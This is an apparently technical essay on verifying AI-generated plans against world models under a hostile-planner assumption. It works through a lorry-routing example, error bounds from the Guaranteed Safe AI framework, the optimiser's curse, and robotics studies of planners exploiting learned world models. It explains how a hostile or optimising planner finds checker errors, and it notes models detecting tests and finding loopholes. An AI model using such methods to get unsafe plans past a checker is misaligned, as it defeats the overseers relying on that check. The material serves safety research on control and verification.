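# Checking AI-Generated Plans Against a World Model When the Planner May Be Hostile

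## Two assumptions about how a plan checker can be wrong

A plan checker is a safeguard for using an AI system whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The AI system, or planner, proposes a plan, which is a sequence of actions or a policy for choosing them. Before anyone acts on the plan, the checker uses a mathematical model of the world to predict what it would do and compares the result with a written standard of safety. Only plans that meet the standard go ahead. The check is only as good as the model, whose errors can be seen either as accidents, unrelated to what the planner wants, or as openings that a hostile planner would look for. Work on plan checkers usually takes the first view. AI control, the field that studies how to use an untrusted AI safely even if it is deliberately trying to cause harm, takes the second.

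*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a plan checker into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A haulage firm that lets an AI system plan routes for a 26-tonne lorry would need all three. The world model predicts what a plan would do. It could be a digital map with every road and the weight limit of every bridge, plus the assumption that a bridge carries any vehicle within its limit. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. It could be that no bridge gives way under the lorry. The verifier is a program that checks the bridges on a proposed route one by one, and either proves that they will all hold if the world model is right, or rejects the route.

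Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can only check how an AI system's outputs relate to its inputs. It can't check outcomes, such as whether a bridge collapses. The verifier can produce an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation, instead of an all-or-nothing proof.

A wrongly accepted plan is one that passes the check but breaks the safety specification when someone carries it out. An error in any of the three parts can let one through. Suppose the map gives a bridge a limit of 30 tonnes, but last winter's floods washed away part of its foundations and it now holds only 15. The verifier's proof can be correct given the map, and the bridge can still collapse under the lorry. The map might instead be accurate, but the route runs under a low railway arch. The firm wrote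 a rule about bridges giving way and forgot about bridges the lorry could hit. Strictly, this plan breaks the rule the firm meant and not the one it wrote, but the firm has still accepted a plan it would have wanted to stop. The verifier may also have a bug, such as skipping the second bridge wherever two stand on the same stretch of road. Proof certificates, which are proofs written so that a small, simple program can check them, reduce the danger from bugs but not from an inaccurate map or an incomplete rule.

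### Accidents and opponents

How much the firm should worry about the flood-damaged bridge depends on why a route would cross it. Engineers have two traditions for such questions, safety and security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines them in the usual way, with safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm.

Safety analysis depends heavily on estimating likelihoods. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a talk on critical embedded systems, Driscoll quotes NASA's C. Michael Holloway, who concluded from studying accidents that they almost always come from a wrong estimate of how likely something was. Designers call a failure "not credible" when it can happen far more often than their own requirements allow. Better estimates are the natural remedy for such mistakes, but a better estimate of how often floods damage bridges is no help against someone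 who deliberately chooses which bridge to damage.

*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) explains the difference in terms of assumptions. In every branch of engineering, a claim that a system works means that it does its job if its environment satisfies certain conditions. In security, the environment "actively seeks to invalidate the System's assumptions". *Schneider on Security* similarly describes attackers as motivated and capable adversaries who exploit unintended aspects of a design. It advises deciding on the threats before designing any defence, since one may otherwise defend against the wrong adversary.

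The best-known image for this contrast comes from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), which is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify users and authorise transactions. Such an exchange may take only two to five messages, but serious flaws in two published protocols went unnoticed for twelve and seventeen years. In Anderson and Needham's terms, ordinary programmers work on Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident, while protocol designers work on Satan's computer, a network controlled by an opponent, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

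Formal logic had exposed many flaws in protocols, though there were some protocols it could not handle. Anderson and Needham found that most of the work was in writing the protocol down formally, and that bugs were usually obvious once somebody had done that. Their main advice was to be explicit, including about starting assumptions. A world model can make a plan checker's assumptions explicit in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models partly by arguing that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model states those beliefs openly. Stating a weight limit does not make it correct, but it gives the firm a specific assumption to check.

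The safety and security traditions are less separate than their definitions suggest. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes how Chinese engineers should translate the two English words, notes that a security event can turn into a safety accident and that a safety mechanism can give attackers a new point of entry. It also cites a rule of thumb from Bloomfield and Rushby that safety concerns the system harming its environment, while security concerns the environment harming the system. A hostile planner doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the system that might harm the world is also the checker's opponent. Safety analysis also considers worst cases. According to *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026), it tends to focus more on whether a system can get into an unsafe state than on how probable that is. So even when somebody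 has considered the worst case, one still has to ask what they let vary.

### The premise of AI control

AI control applies the security engineer's assumption to the AI system itself. Its researchers need not believe that a given system means harm, only that nobody can yet establish whether it does and that a safeguard should work either way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes the control of highly capable systems that may try to undermine their controls as a particularly challenging frontier. Testing a system may not reveal its motives, because models can now often detect that they are in a test, which Casper and colleagues say makes the results less trustworthy. A harmful system that recognised the test would be expected to behave as well as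 a harmless one.

Control researchers therefore ask whether the untrusted system could cause harm, rather than what its motives are. A red team of people or AI systems takes the untrusted system's role and tries to defeat the safeguard and cause the harm. If the red team fails, that is evidence that the untrusted system could not succeed either.

The inference also assumes that the AI system is no better at the job than its stand-ins. In *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues (2004) made the general point that defending an internet system has to start from a realistic model of the threat, which requires assessing what the adversary can do. If that assessment is wrong, the test is worth little. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues use this as an argument for proofs, noting that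 OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They argue that an adversary may always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs unless there is a strong guarantee to the contrary.

### What each approach takes the worst case over

Let *π* be a plan, *M* the world model, and *U* the set of values that the model's unknowns might take. For the lorry, *U* could contain every loaded weight from 24 to 26 tonnes. *M*(*π*, *u*) is the outcome that the model predicts when the unknowns have the value *u*, and *W*(*π*) is what would really happen. The verifier accepts *π* if *M*(*π*, *u*) meets the safety specification for every *u* in *U*, whatever *W*(*π*) is. If the specification and the verifier are correct, a wrongly accepted plan is one for which every *M*(*π*, *u*) meets the specification but *W*(*π*)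 does not.

The condition "for every *u*" covers the worst case and can be demanding. Because no model predicts people well, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a nondeterministic model, which lists the ways a person might behave without giving them probabilities. The verifier must cover every behavior on the list. If these lists are broad enough that the real outcome, *W*(*π*), is always among the predicted outcomes, the world model is a sound over-approximation. No plan can then be wrongly accepted, because the verifier has already found the real outcome acceptable. The planner's intentions and abilities make no difference in that case, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues can leave open how developers produced the AI system and allow it to remain a black box.

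They do ask for roughly this. One of their criteria is that the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and over-approximate them where feasible. But the verifier uses only *M* and cannot check *M* itself. The proof assumes that *M* is correct, except for a cap on the chance that it is wrong at each step.

Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, writes from the perspective of safety engineering, which aims for justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe in its intended setting. Current world models predict well, but they often leave out operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and safety constraints. Her example is an autonomous vehicle that engineers validated for certain weather and sensors. When visibility drops, something has to detect that the assumptions no longer hold and work out what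 that means for safety, and a model that predicts traffic accurately does not do this by itself.

The most extreme worst-case approach is to use no world model and require the specification to hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues place this option at the top of their scale of world models. It removes any gap between model and reality, but the haulage firm could never send out a lorry, because in some possible world every bridge is down. Even the less ambitious versions are some way off for the largest systems. Casper and colleagues judge that quantitative verification is not yet common or practical for frontier AI.

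A control test takes the worst case over the planner's choices. Let *K* be the set of plans that the planner is capable of finding. The safeguard is good enough if no plan in *K* both gets past it and does harm, and testers use the red team's results to estimate whether this is true. They assume the worst about the planner's intentions but have to measure its capability, because a planner of unlimited ability would find any flaw that existed. A red team can find an error that nobody listed in advance, but the testers need some way other than the firm's own map to learn what would have happened to the lorry.

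| | AI control | World-model verification |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's intentions | Worst case | Irrelevant if the model is right |
| Planner's capability | An estimate from tests | Irrelevant if the model is right |
| Unknowns that the model lists | Whatever values occur in the test | Worst case |
| Errors that the model does not list | Visible if the red team finds them | Absent by assumption, or capped by a probability |

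### Three planners

The planner starts to matter in the last row of the table. Suppose the firm's map covers 1,000 bridges and overstates the strength of ten, which will not hold the lorry. The numbers are made up, but they show how the effect of the same ten errors depends on the planner.

An indifferent planner chooses routes for reasons unrelated to the map's errors, such as the order in which customers called. The map's mistakes are then non-adversarial errors, meaning that their location does not depend on what the planner is looking for. If a route crosses ten bridges and any bridge is as likely as any other, roughly one route in ten includes a bad one. This rate falls roughly in proportion to the number of errors, so surveyors who correct nine of the ten errors reduce it to about one route in a hundred.

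An optimising planner searches for the shortest route that the verifier will accept. It does not deliberately target bad bridges, but it tends to choose bridges whose strength the map overstates, because they appear to offer shortcuts that do not exist in reality. If the map understates a bridge's strength, the lorry only takes a needless but safe detour. If one of the ten bridges is on the short road to the town that receives 40 per cent of the deliveries, about 40 per cent of the routes cross it.

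Specifications have the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for "harm" may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the proxy. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Casper and colleagues report that systems that find loopholes are now a leading concern among people who build evaluations for AI systems.

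A hostile planner searches for accepted plans that do harm. ("Hostile" describes what the search selects for and implies nothing about an AI system's feelings.) The number of errors hardly matters for this planner. Correcting nine bridges out of ten made the indifferent planner ten times safer, but it doesn't make the hostile planner any safer if that planner can find the tenth. The hostile planner can also use an error on a road that no efficient route would take, which the optimising planner would not use. It is limited by whether it can find the error, which depends on its capability and what it knows about the real bridges.

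A crash alone does not show which planner sent the lorry into the river. A planner minimising distance and a planner trying to collapse the bridge can both choose the shortest route to the town. A year of safe deliveries under the indifferent planner is decent evidence about the next year with that planner, weaker evidence about an optimising one, and almost no evidence about a hostile one, because the indifferent planner was not looking for the weak bridge.

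## The error bound in the Guaranteed Safe AI paper

Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect world models to be perfect. A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* shows how a proof about an imperfect model can still give a probability of safety in the real world, by multiplying a small chance of error over the steps of a plan. The arithmetic is right, but the chance of error depends on which plan the verifier is checking, and therefore on who chose the plan.

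### What the definition requires

Under the paper's Definition 3.1, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that meet three criteria. The specification must express how much risk society accepts, which people should ideally decide by deliberating together. The verifier must show quantitatively that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximate those effects.

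An appendix formalizes this. A world model is a function *m* that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A verifier *V* takes a policy *π* and a model *m*, and computes or estimates how well *π* satisfies the specification. The system qualifies if *V*(*π*, *m*) lies in some permissible range. Only the definition's coverage criterion refers to the real world, and the most demanding part of that criterion applies only "if feasible".

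How well a model meets the criterion depends on how people built it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The examples in the right-hand column apply their scale to the haulage firm.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | A route planner trained on past deliveries, with no map to check it against |
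| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts whether a lorry on a given route will arrive |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | A program that proposes causes of bridge failure and has to give engineers' theories enough weight |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The same causes, after structural engineers have checked each one |
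| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws | Strength limits derived from the physics of steel, concrete and riverbeds |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | A lorry that stays in the depot |

One system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its own sensors and looser ones of the people around it. Up to Level 3, trust in a model is based on tests and expert judgement, which leave some chance of error. The footnote covers how that chance affects the guarantee.

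### From one step to a whole plan

Suppose a plan has *n* steps, and there is reason to believe the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. If the verifier has proved the plan safe according to the model, the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*.

Dalrymple and colleagues state this result without deriving it, but the derivation takes only a few lines. The model counts as wrong at a step if the actual outcome is not among those it allowed.

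1. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − *ε*.
2. If it was right at the first step, it is right at the second with probability at least 1 − *ε*, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − *ε*)².
3. By the same reasoning, it is right at all *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*.
4. If it is right at every step, the real course of events is one that the verifier covered, and the verifier has proved that all of those are safe.

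The true probability of safety may be higher, because many errors in a model do no harm.

For *ε* = 0.001 and *n* = 100, the bound is 0.999^100, or about 0.905. With a model that is right 999 times in 1,000, almost one plan in ten could therefore still fail. Over 1,000 steps, the bound falls to 0.37. Being 99.9 per cent sure of a plan that long would require an *ε* of about one in a million.

The errors at different steps don't have to be independent, but *ε* must hold at each step given that the model has been right so far. If *ε* is only the overall error rate at each step, adding up the rates gives a safe but slightly weaker bound of 1 − *nε*, or 0.9 in the example. Any risk the verifier found must be added to the risk of model error. If the verifier proved only that the route fails at most once in 1,000 trips according to the map, the real chance of failure could be as high as 0.095 plus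 0.001.

Shorter plans are safer under this bound. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or else shut down or switch to a safe mode. The time limit also makes the verifier's job easier. But splitting a long plan into shorter ones does not change the overall bound unless someone uses the breaks to correct the model. Ten consecutive 100-step plans have the same 0.37 bound as one 1,000-step plan.

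### Where a value for *ε* could come from

The obvious way to estimate *ε* is to test the model. About 3,000 predictions without an error would give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.001, but only if the tests are a random sample of the steps that the plan will take.

Suppose the haulage firm takes 10,000 bridge crossings from its delivery records, surveys the bridges, and finds that the map was wrong for ten of the crossings, an error rate of 0.001. All ten were crossings of the same flood-damaged bridge, on a back road that the firm's vans rarely use. A planned route over that bridge is certain to meet an error there, even though the average rate is one in 1,000.

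In general, if a plan visits no state more than *k* times as often as the test data did, its average error rate per step is at most *kε*. A route that uses the damaged bridge for one of its ten crossings uses it 100 times as often as the delivery records did, and the map is wrong for one crossing in ten. If a plan uses a bridge that never occurs in the records, *k* has no upper limit and the tests provide no evidence about that crossing.

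Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar criticism of testing AI systems directly. They give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. This record suggests a very low failure rate, but it may stop being a good guide if human drivers get used to such vehicles and drive more aggressively around them. They advise developers to assume that such changes will happen, partly because powerful AI is likely to create new situations itself. An *ε* that comes from testing the world model is open to the same criticism. The footnote avoids this problem by assuming that *ε* already holds for the steps in question. That is reasonable for what they call "a very simple example", but anyone who uses the bound still has to find a credible value of *ε*, which is the hard part.

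### When the planner chooses from many plans

So far the plan has been fixed. Suppose instead that the planner can choose from *N* unsafe plans, and that the checker wrongly accepts each one with probability *ε*. If the mistakes are independent, the checker rejects all *N* with probability (1 − *ε*)^*N*, so at least one would pass with probability 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*. For a checker that stops 999 out of 1,000 unsafe plans (*ε* = 0.001), that probability is 0.63 with 1,000 plans and above 0.9999 with 10,000.

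To keep the probability at 1 per cent for 10,000 plans, *ε* would have to be about one in a million. *N* grows with the planner's computing power, so a checker that was good enough for one planner may not be good enough for its successor.

The independence assumption often overstates the probability that at least one unsafe route passes. Routes share bridges, and if all 10,000 unsafe routes depend on the same uncertain bridge, they pass or fail together and the probability is back to 0.001. Real sets of plans fall between full independence and full dependence. The planner also has to find an unsafe plan that will pass. If it can't tell which ones will, and the firm allows it ten submissions, its chance of getting one through is about 1 per cent.

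Even without any search, the planner's intentions change what a passed check means. Suppose half the routes that an indifferent planner proposes are unsafe, and the checker accepts every safe route and one unsafe route in 1,000. About one accepted route in 1,000 is then unsafe. If a hostile planner proposes only unsafe routes, the checker still accepts one in 1,000, but every route it accepts is unsafe. The firm therefore can't use the checker's error rate alone to work out how far to trust an accepted plan.

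### The optimiser's curse

A planner that isn't hostile can also choose plans that the model overrates. When a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be picked. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect, the optimiser's curse, in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

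Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let *a* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option that is really best. *a*'s estimate is at least as high as *b*'s, and *a*'s true value is no higher than *b*'s. So *a*'s estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as *b*'s does. Which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so *b*'s error averages zero, and *a*'s must average zero or more.

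In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, every option has a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate then falls short of that estimate by an average of 0.85 when there are three options and 1.54 when there are ten. Real differences between the options reduce this shortfall, but by less than the 2006 paper reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, that paper gave an average shortfall of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced this figure to a mistake in their simulation and raised it to 0.54. The shortfall is this large even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

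The effect is also smaller when the options share errors. If the firm's map overstates the strength of every bridge equally, no route gains an advantage, although all are less safe than they look.

Planners usually compare far more than ten options. Suppose the firm's planner looks at 1,000 routes and scores each by the time it would save. The true savings follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The map's errors do the same, independently, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 14 minutes. By the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking route therefore has a predicted saving of about 46 minutes. Since true savings and errors vary equally, each accounts for half of that, and the route really saves about 23 minutes.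 (With both standard deviations set to one, the score is about 4.6, of which 2.3 is error.)

The firm is still better off by 23 minutes. The danger is that the missing 23 minutes may come from bridges that the map wrongly shows as able to carry the lorry. Experimenters have measured planners exploiting errors in learned models in a similar way.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are, then choosing the option with the best adjusted estimate. In this example, the adjustment halves every score, so the firm still picks the same route but now expects the right saving. If the map were less reliable for some roads than for others, the adjustment would also shift the choice towards the better-known roads.

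Searching less also reduces the overestimate. If the planner stops at the first route with a predicted saving of at least 20 minutes, the average prediction is about 26 minutes, which overstates the real saving by only 13. For a related reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that an AI system can satisfy completely, to "relieve optimisation pressure".

Neither remedy works if the planner is looking for the errors. Suppose it knew where the map was wrong and picked the route whose saving the map overstated most. The predicted saving would be about 32 minutes, but the real saving would average zero. After halving the score, the firm would still expect 16 minutes. The adjustment relies on errors entering the chosen plan by chance, in proportions that someone can estimate beforehand.

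Ben-Haim's more basic worry about the Bayesian remedy is where its probabilities would come from. His alternative uses no probabilities and instead calculates how wrong an estimate could be before the option fails a minimum requirement. Suppose the map rates a bridge at 40 tonnes, its typical error is 5 tonnes, and the lorry weighs 26 tonnes. The bridge will hold unless the map overstates its strength by more than 14 tonnes, or 2.8 times the typical error. If the map never overstates a bridge's strength by that much, every bridge with this margin will hold, whatever the planner's reason for choosing it.

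### Why containment works against any planner

Adding a margin larger than any possible error is a simple way to get a sound over-approximation, a model whose predicted outcomes always include the real one. The firm could build one by giving each bridge a range of possible strengths and having the verifier use the lowest. If every bridge's true strength lies within its range, no accepted route can include a bridge that gives way, even if most of the lowest figures are far below the true strengths.

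A hostile planner then gains nothing by searching through more plans, because the chance of a wrongly accepted plan is zero for each plan, and 1 − (1 − 0)^*N* is zero for every *N*. The plan an optimising planner picks may still save less time than expected, but the bridges will hold.

The proof behind a Level 4 model would have to establish this kind of containment for the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction by comparing two procedures that start from the same real state. The first lets physics run for a step and then describes the result in the model's terms. The second describes the starting state in the model's terms and then runs the model for a step. The model is sound if the second procedure allows every result the first can produce. If this holds for every state, it holds for plans of any length, because the argument applies again at each step.

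The condition has to hold everywhere the planner can reach, which is much stricter than requiring a low error rate. A hostile planner can exploit a single bridge with a wrong range, and a more capable planner can reach more places. Ranges that covered every route the firm's old planner could find may not cover the routes a new one finds.

Containment can fail even when every number in the model is right. Suppose a bridge can carry 30 tonnes and the map records this correctly, but the model considers only one lorry at a time. The planner submits two routes that each send a 26-tonne lorry over the bridge at the same moment. Each route passes the check by itself, but together they put 52 tonnes on the bridge. The model omits the interaction between plans, which a survey of bridges would not have revealed.

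Restricting the plans can make the demand manageable. For models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the specification should also require the system to stay where the theories are known to be accurate. The firm could likewise require lorries to keep to roads surveyed since the floods and cross bridges one at a time. If the lorry starts within these limits, the model covers everything that can happen at the first step. The verifier has proved that all of those outcomes are within the limits too, so the model also covers the second step, and so on to the end of the plan. Containment then has to hold everywhere within the limits, but not outside them.

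Dalrymple and colleagues are fairly confident that such regions exist for physics. Quantum gravity, for instance, seems irrelevant to present AI systems. They see the immense computation required as one of the main obstacles, and suggest building approximate models from smaller ones, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. People disagree about how far this could be done for larger and messier parts of the world.

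### The case for imperfect models

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. One of their answers is that a world model can and should include its own uncertainty. If the verifier takes that uncertainty into account, a less reliable model produces a weaker guarantee rather than a misleading one.

The error bound works well if the planner has no information that the world model lacks. Suppose the model puts the chance that floods have weakened a certain bridge at one in 1,000, and the specification tolerates a risk of one in 500. The verifier accepts a route over the bridge, which is reasonable if the planner picked the route because it is short. But if the planner may be hostile and may know about the damage, its choice of that bridge is itself evidence that the true risk is higher. The paper's formal definition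 uses a set of probability distributions, so the verifier can require the plan to be safe under every distribution in the set, which is containment again with distributions in place of outcomes. If the set includes a distribution in which the bridge is certain to fail, the verifier rejects the route.

The Guaranteed Safe AI paper also answers the objection that no sufficiently accurate world model could exist. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can carry out complicated plans very reliably, and the paper argues that if a system can do that, the world must be predictable enough for such a model to be possible. This is a good reply, but it is less helpful to a firm that has to build the model, because the accurate model may exist only inside the planner. The planner also has the easier task, since it needs to predict what its own plan will do, while the checker needs a model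 that holds for every plan it might receive.

The Guaranteed Safe AI paper also defends world models on the grounds that they make assumptions explicit. This argument is strongest when people can also check the assumptions. Surveyors would know what to measure to check that every bridge holds at least its lowest listed weight, but they wouldn't know where to look to check that the model is wrong at most once in 1,000 steps.

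There is also a more practical case for imperfect models. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy for playing chess well, so a good model of the world may be easier to get than a policy that people can understand. Suppose developers want to be sure that nobody can beat their chess program within a certain number of moves. They could have people play against it, but the testers might never try the winning line. Or they could train a second model on the rules of chess, estimate how often it gets them wrong, and use that model to prove that the program can't lose in that many moves. The proof would cover every line of play that the learned rules allow, and anyone could see what it assumed. It would be much better evidence than test games, even though the learned rules may contain mistakes. But the estimated error rate would be an average over positions,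 and the chess program might steer the game towards positions where the learned rules are wrong.

The developers could also watch the games and stop the program as soon as a move contradicts the learned rules. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such runtime monitoring for AI systems generally, together with a trustworthy backup, because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't safely be switched off. How much monitoring helps depends on whether the model's mistakes can be detected before they do harm. If a sensor on the bridge measures more sag than the map predicts when the front wheels roll on, the driver may still have time to reverse, but the backup takes over too late if the first sign of a mistake is the bridge collapsing.

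## Planners that search against learned world models

The haulage firm's planner picked routes affected by map errors because the errors made those routes look shorter than they were. Robotics researchers can measure how often this happens by having a planner search against a learned world model, then running each plan in a simulator to see what it really does. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran standard planners on world models released by other researchers and executed the plan after every round of search. On some tasks the planners found good plans early and then replaced them with plans that failed.

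These world models are neural networks. An encoder turns an image of the scene into a set of numbers called a latent state, and the model predicts how a sequence of actions will change that state. The planner receives an image of the goal. A plan's predicted cost is mainly the distance between its predicted final state and the goal's latent state. Its true cost is the distance between the state the simulator actually reaches and the goal's latent state.

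These learned world models are Level 1 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, which means they are trained black-box simulators. They have no separate safety specification or verifier, but a low predicted cost serves as a passed check. A plan that the model wrongly predicts will reach the goal therefore corresponds to a wrongly accepted plan. Tian and colleagues call this an adversarial plan, after the adversarial examples of image recognition, which are inputs optimised to make a classifier confidently give the wrong label.

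### How the cross-entropy method searches

In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. A plan has 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicts one state per block. The main planner in the study uses the cross-entropy method.

1. The planner starts with a broad probability distribution over action sequences and draws 300 sequences from it.
2. The world model predicts where each sequence leads, and the planner computes the predicted cost.
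3. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. It refits the distribution to those 30, so that the next 300 sequences resemble them.
5. After 30 rounds it returns the mean of the distribution as its plan.

By then the planner has used the model 9,000 times without using the simulator. A sequence can rank among the best 30 because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost, so the optimiser's curse applies here too. The cross-entropy method can make the curse worse, because it uses the best sequences from each round to guide the next round's search. If a model error helps a sequence get selected, it also draws more of the next round's candidates towards the same error.

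### More search, worse plans

Tian and colleagues ran 148 Wall problems on the world model DINO-WM. The share of problems the current plan solved rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 0.39 after 30. A 60-round search brought it down to 0.28. The predicted cost fell for all 30 rounds, but the true cost rose after the eleventh, so anyone watching only the model's figures would have seen steady progress.

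The planner found a working plan in at least one round for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those, or 52 per cent. On all 61 Wall problems where Tian and colleagues could compare the two, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier working plan, so the planner was operating as designed when it replaced the working plan.

This is partly because the surviving candidates come to differ mostly in how wrong the model is about them. At round 10, on average 85 per cent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates reflected a difference in their true costs. At round 20 only 44 per cent did, and the rest was model error.

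Some of the failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data. Forbidding such actions raised final success on Wall to 0.52. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, it reduced success from 0.64 to 0.61, because the failing plans there mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

The study covered thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used a second planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which weights all its candidates by predicted cost instead of keeping a fixed number of them. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8 per cent.

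Planners that don't rely on random sampling have the same problem. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, studied one that repeatedly adjusts a plan in whatever direction most reduces the predicted cost. They executed its plans from 720 saved positions in a simulated maze. The first 10 adjustments cut the real error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90, it had risen to 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, found a similar pattern. A planner given 4, 8 or 12 updates at one decision solved 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, respectively. This is weak evidence, since every change occurred in one of the eight scenes.

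### Why the model's own scores don't help

If the model gave failing plans more suspicious scores than successful ones, a checker could use those scores to reject them. Tian and colleagues tested this using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Across all possible pairs of one failing plan and one successful plan, the AUROC is the share in which the failing plan has the more suspicious score, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

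Predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Given one failing and one successful Wall plan, rejecting the one with the higher predicted cost would be right about 51 times in 100. Standard methods for detecting unusual inputs reached at most 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. They had little to detect because the predicted endings looked ordinary. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real image would be.

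A score like this can fail because it measures the wrong thing or because the predictions it uses are wrong. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by computing the same cost on predicted and real outcomes. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the cost had an AUROC of 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predicted ones. When they compared a successful and a failed plan for the same task, the predicted cost favoured the successful one in only 25 per cent of pairs. Since the cost measured success well on real outcomes, the errors came from the world model.

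More search did not help there either. A search four times as large lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks, but the changes in predicted cost were almost uncorrelated with the changes in real cost. The model was also unreliable for evaluating action sequences taken from demonstrations. When Jia and colleagues used it to choose among 30 of these sequences for each of 168 new tasks, the chosen sequences solved at most 87 tasks. Averaging the 30 sequences without the model solved 127.

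In 19 of the planner's 25 failures in their Wall experiments, a simple scripted path through the door had a lower predicted cost than the best candidate in the final round, so the planner would have chosen that path if it had tried it. This is compatible with what Tian and colleagues found, since a model can score a failing plan better than a clumsy success and still score a clean path better than both. Whether the search missed a better-scoring path matters less for checking plans than for building a better planner, because a checker accepts any submitted plan that scores well enough.

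Test results also depend on which plans people use to test the model. Liu and colleagues gave one model sets of eight candidate plans and used it to pick the best. It picked correctly 27 per cent of the time when the plans were action sequences recorded during earlier runs, about twice the 12.5 per cent expected by chance. That fell to 12 per cent when a long search had optimised the plans against the same model. Testing the haulage firm's plan checker on past routes could likewise overstate how well it judges optimised plans.

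### The round-trip check

A plan's actions should be consistent with the results the model predicts for them. Tian and colleagues used this to build a repair. They trained a small network on real sequences to infer which action led from one state to the next. During the search, the network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner adds any mismatch with the planned actions to the cost. This penalizes a plan that includes large movements when its predicted states show small ones. They call this the round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

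The network can't recover every action, because the model predicts only one state for every five actions and different sequences can end in the same place. For example, moving two steps right and one step left has the same result as moving one step right. The check therefore compares the sum of the actions in each block of five. On TwoRoom, another task with a door between two rooms, the network could infer these sums almost perfectly, but it predicted individual actions no better than guessing the average action would.

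If *c* is the predicted cost, *r* the mismatch and *λ* the weight of the penalty, the planner now minimises *c* + *λr*. It prefers a good plan to a bad one that the model overrates if

*λ*[*r*(bad) − *r*(good)] > *c*(good) − *c*(bad).

The check works only if the bad plan is less consistent with its own prediction than the good plan is, by enough to outweigh the model's error in scoring the bad plan higher. Nothing guarantees this, so the case for the check is empirical.

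| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems that the final plan lost | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
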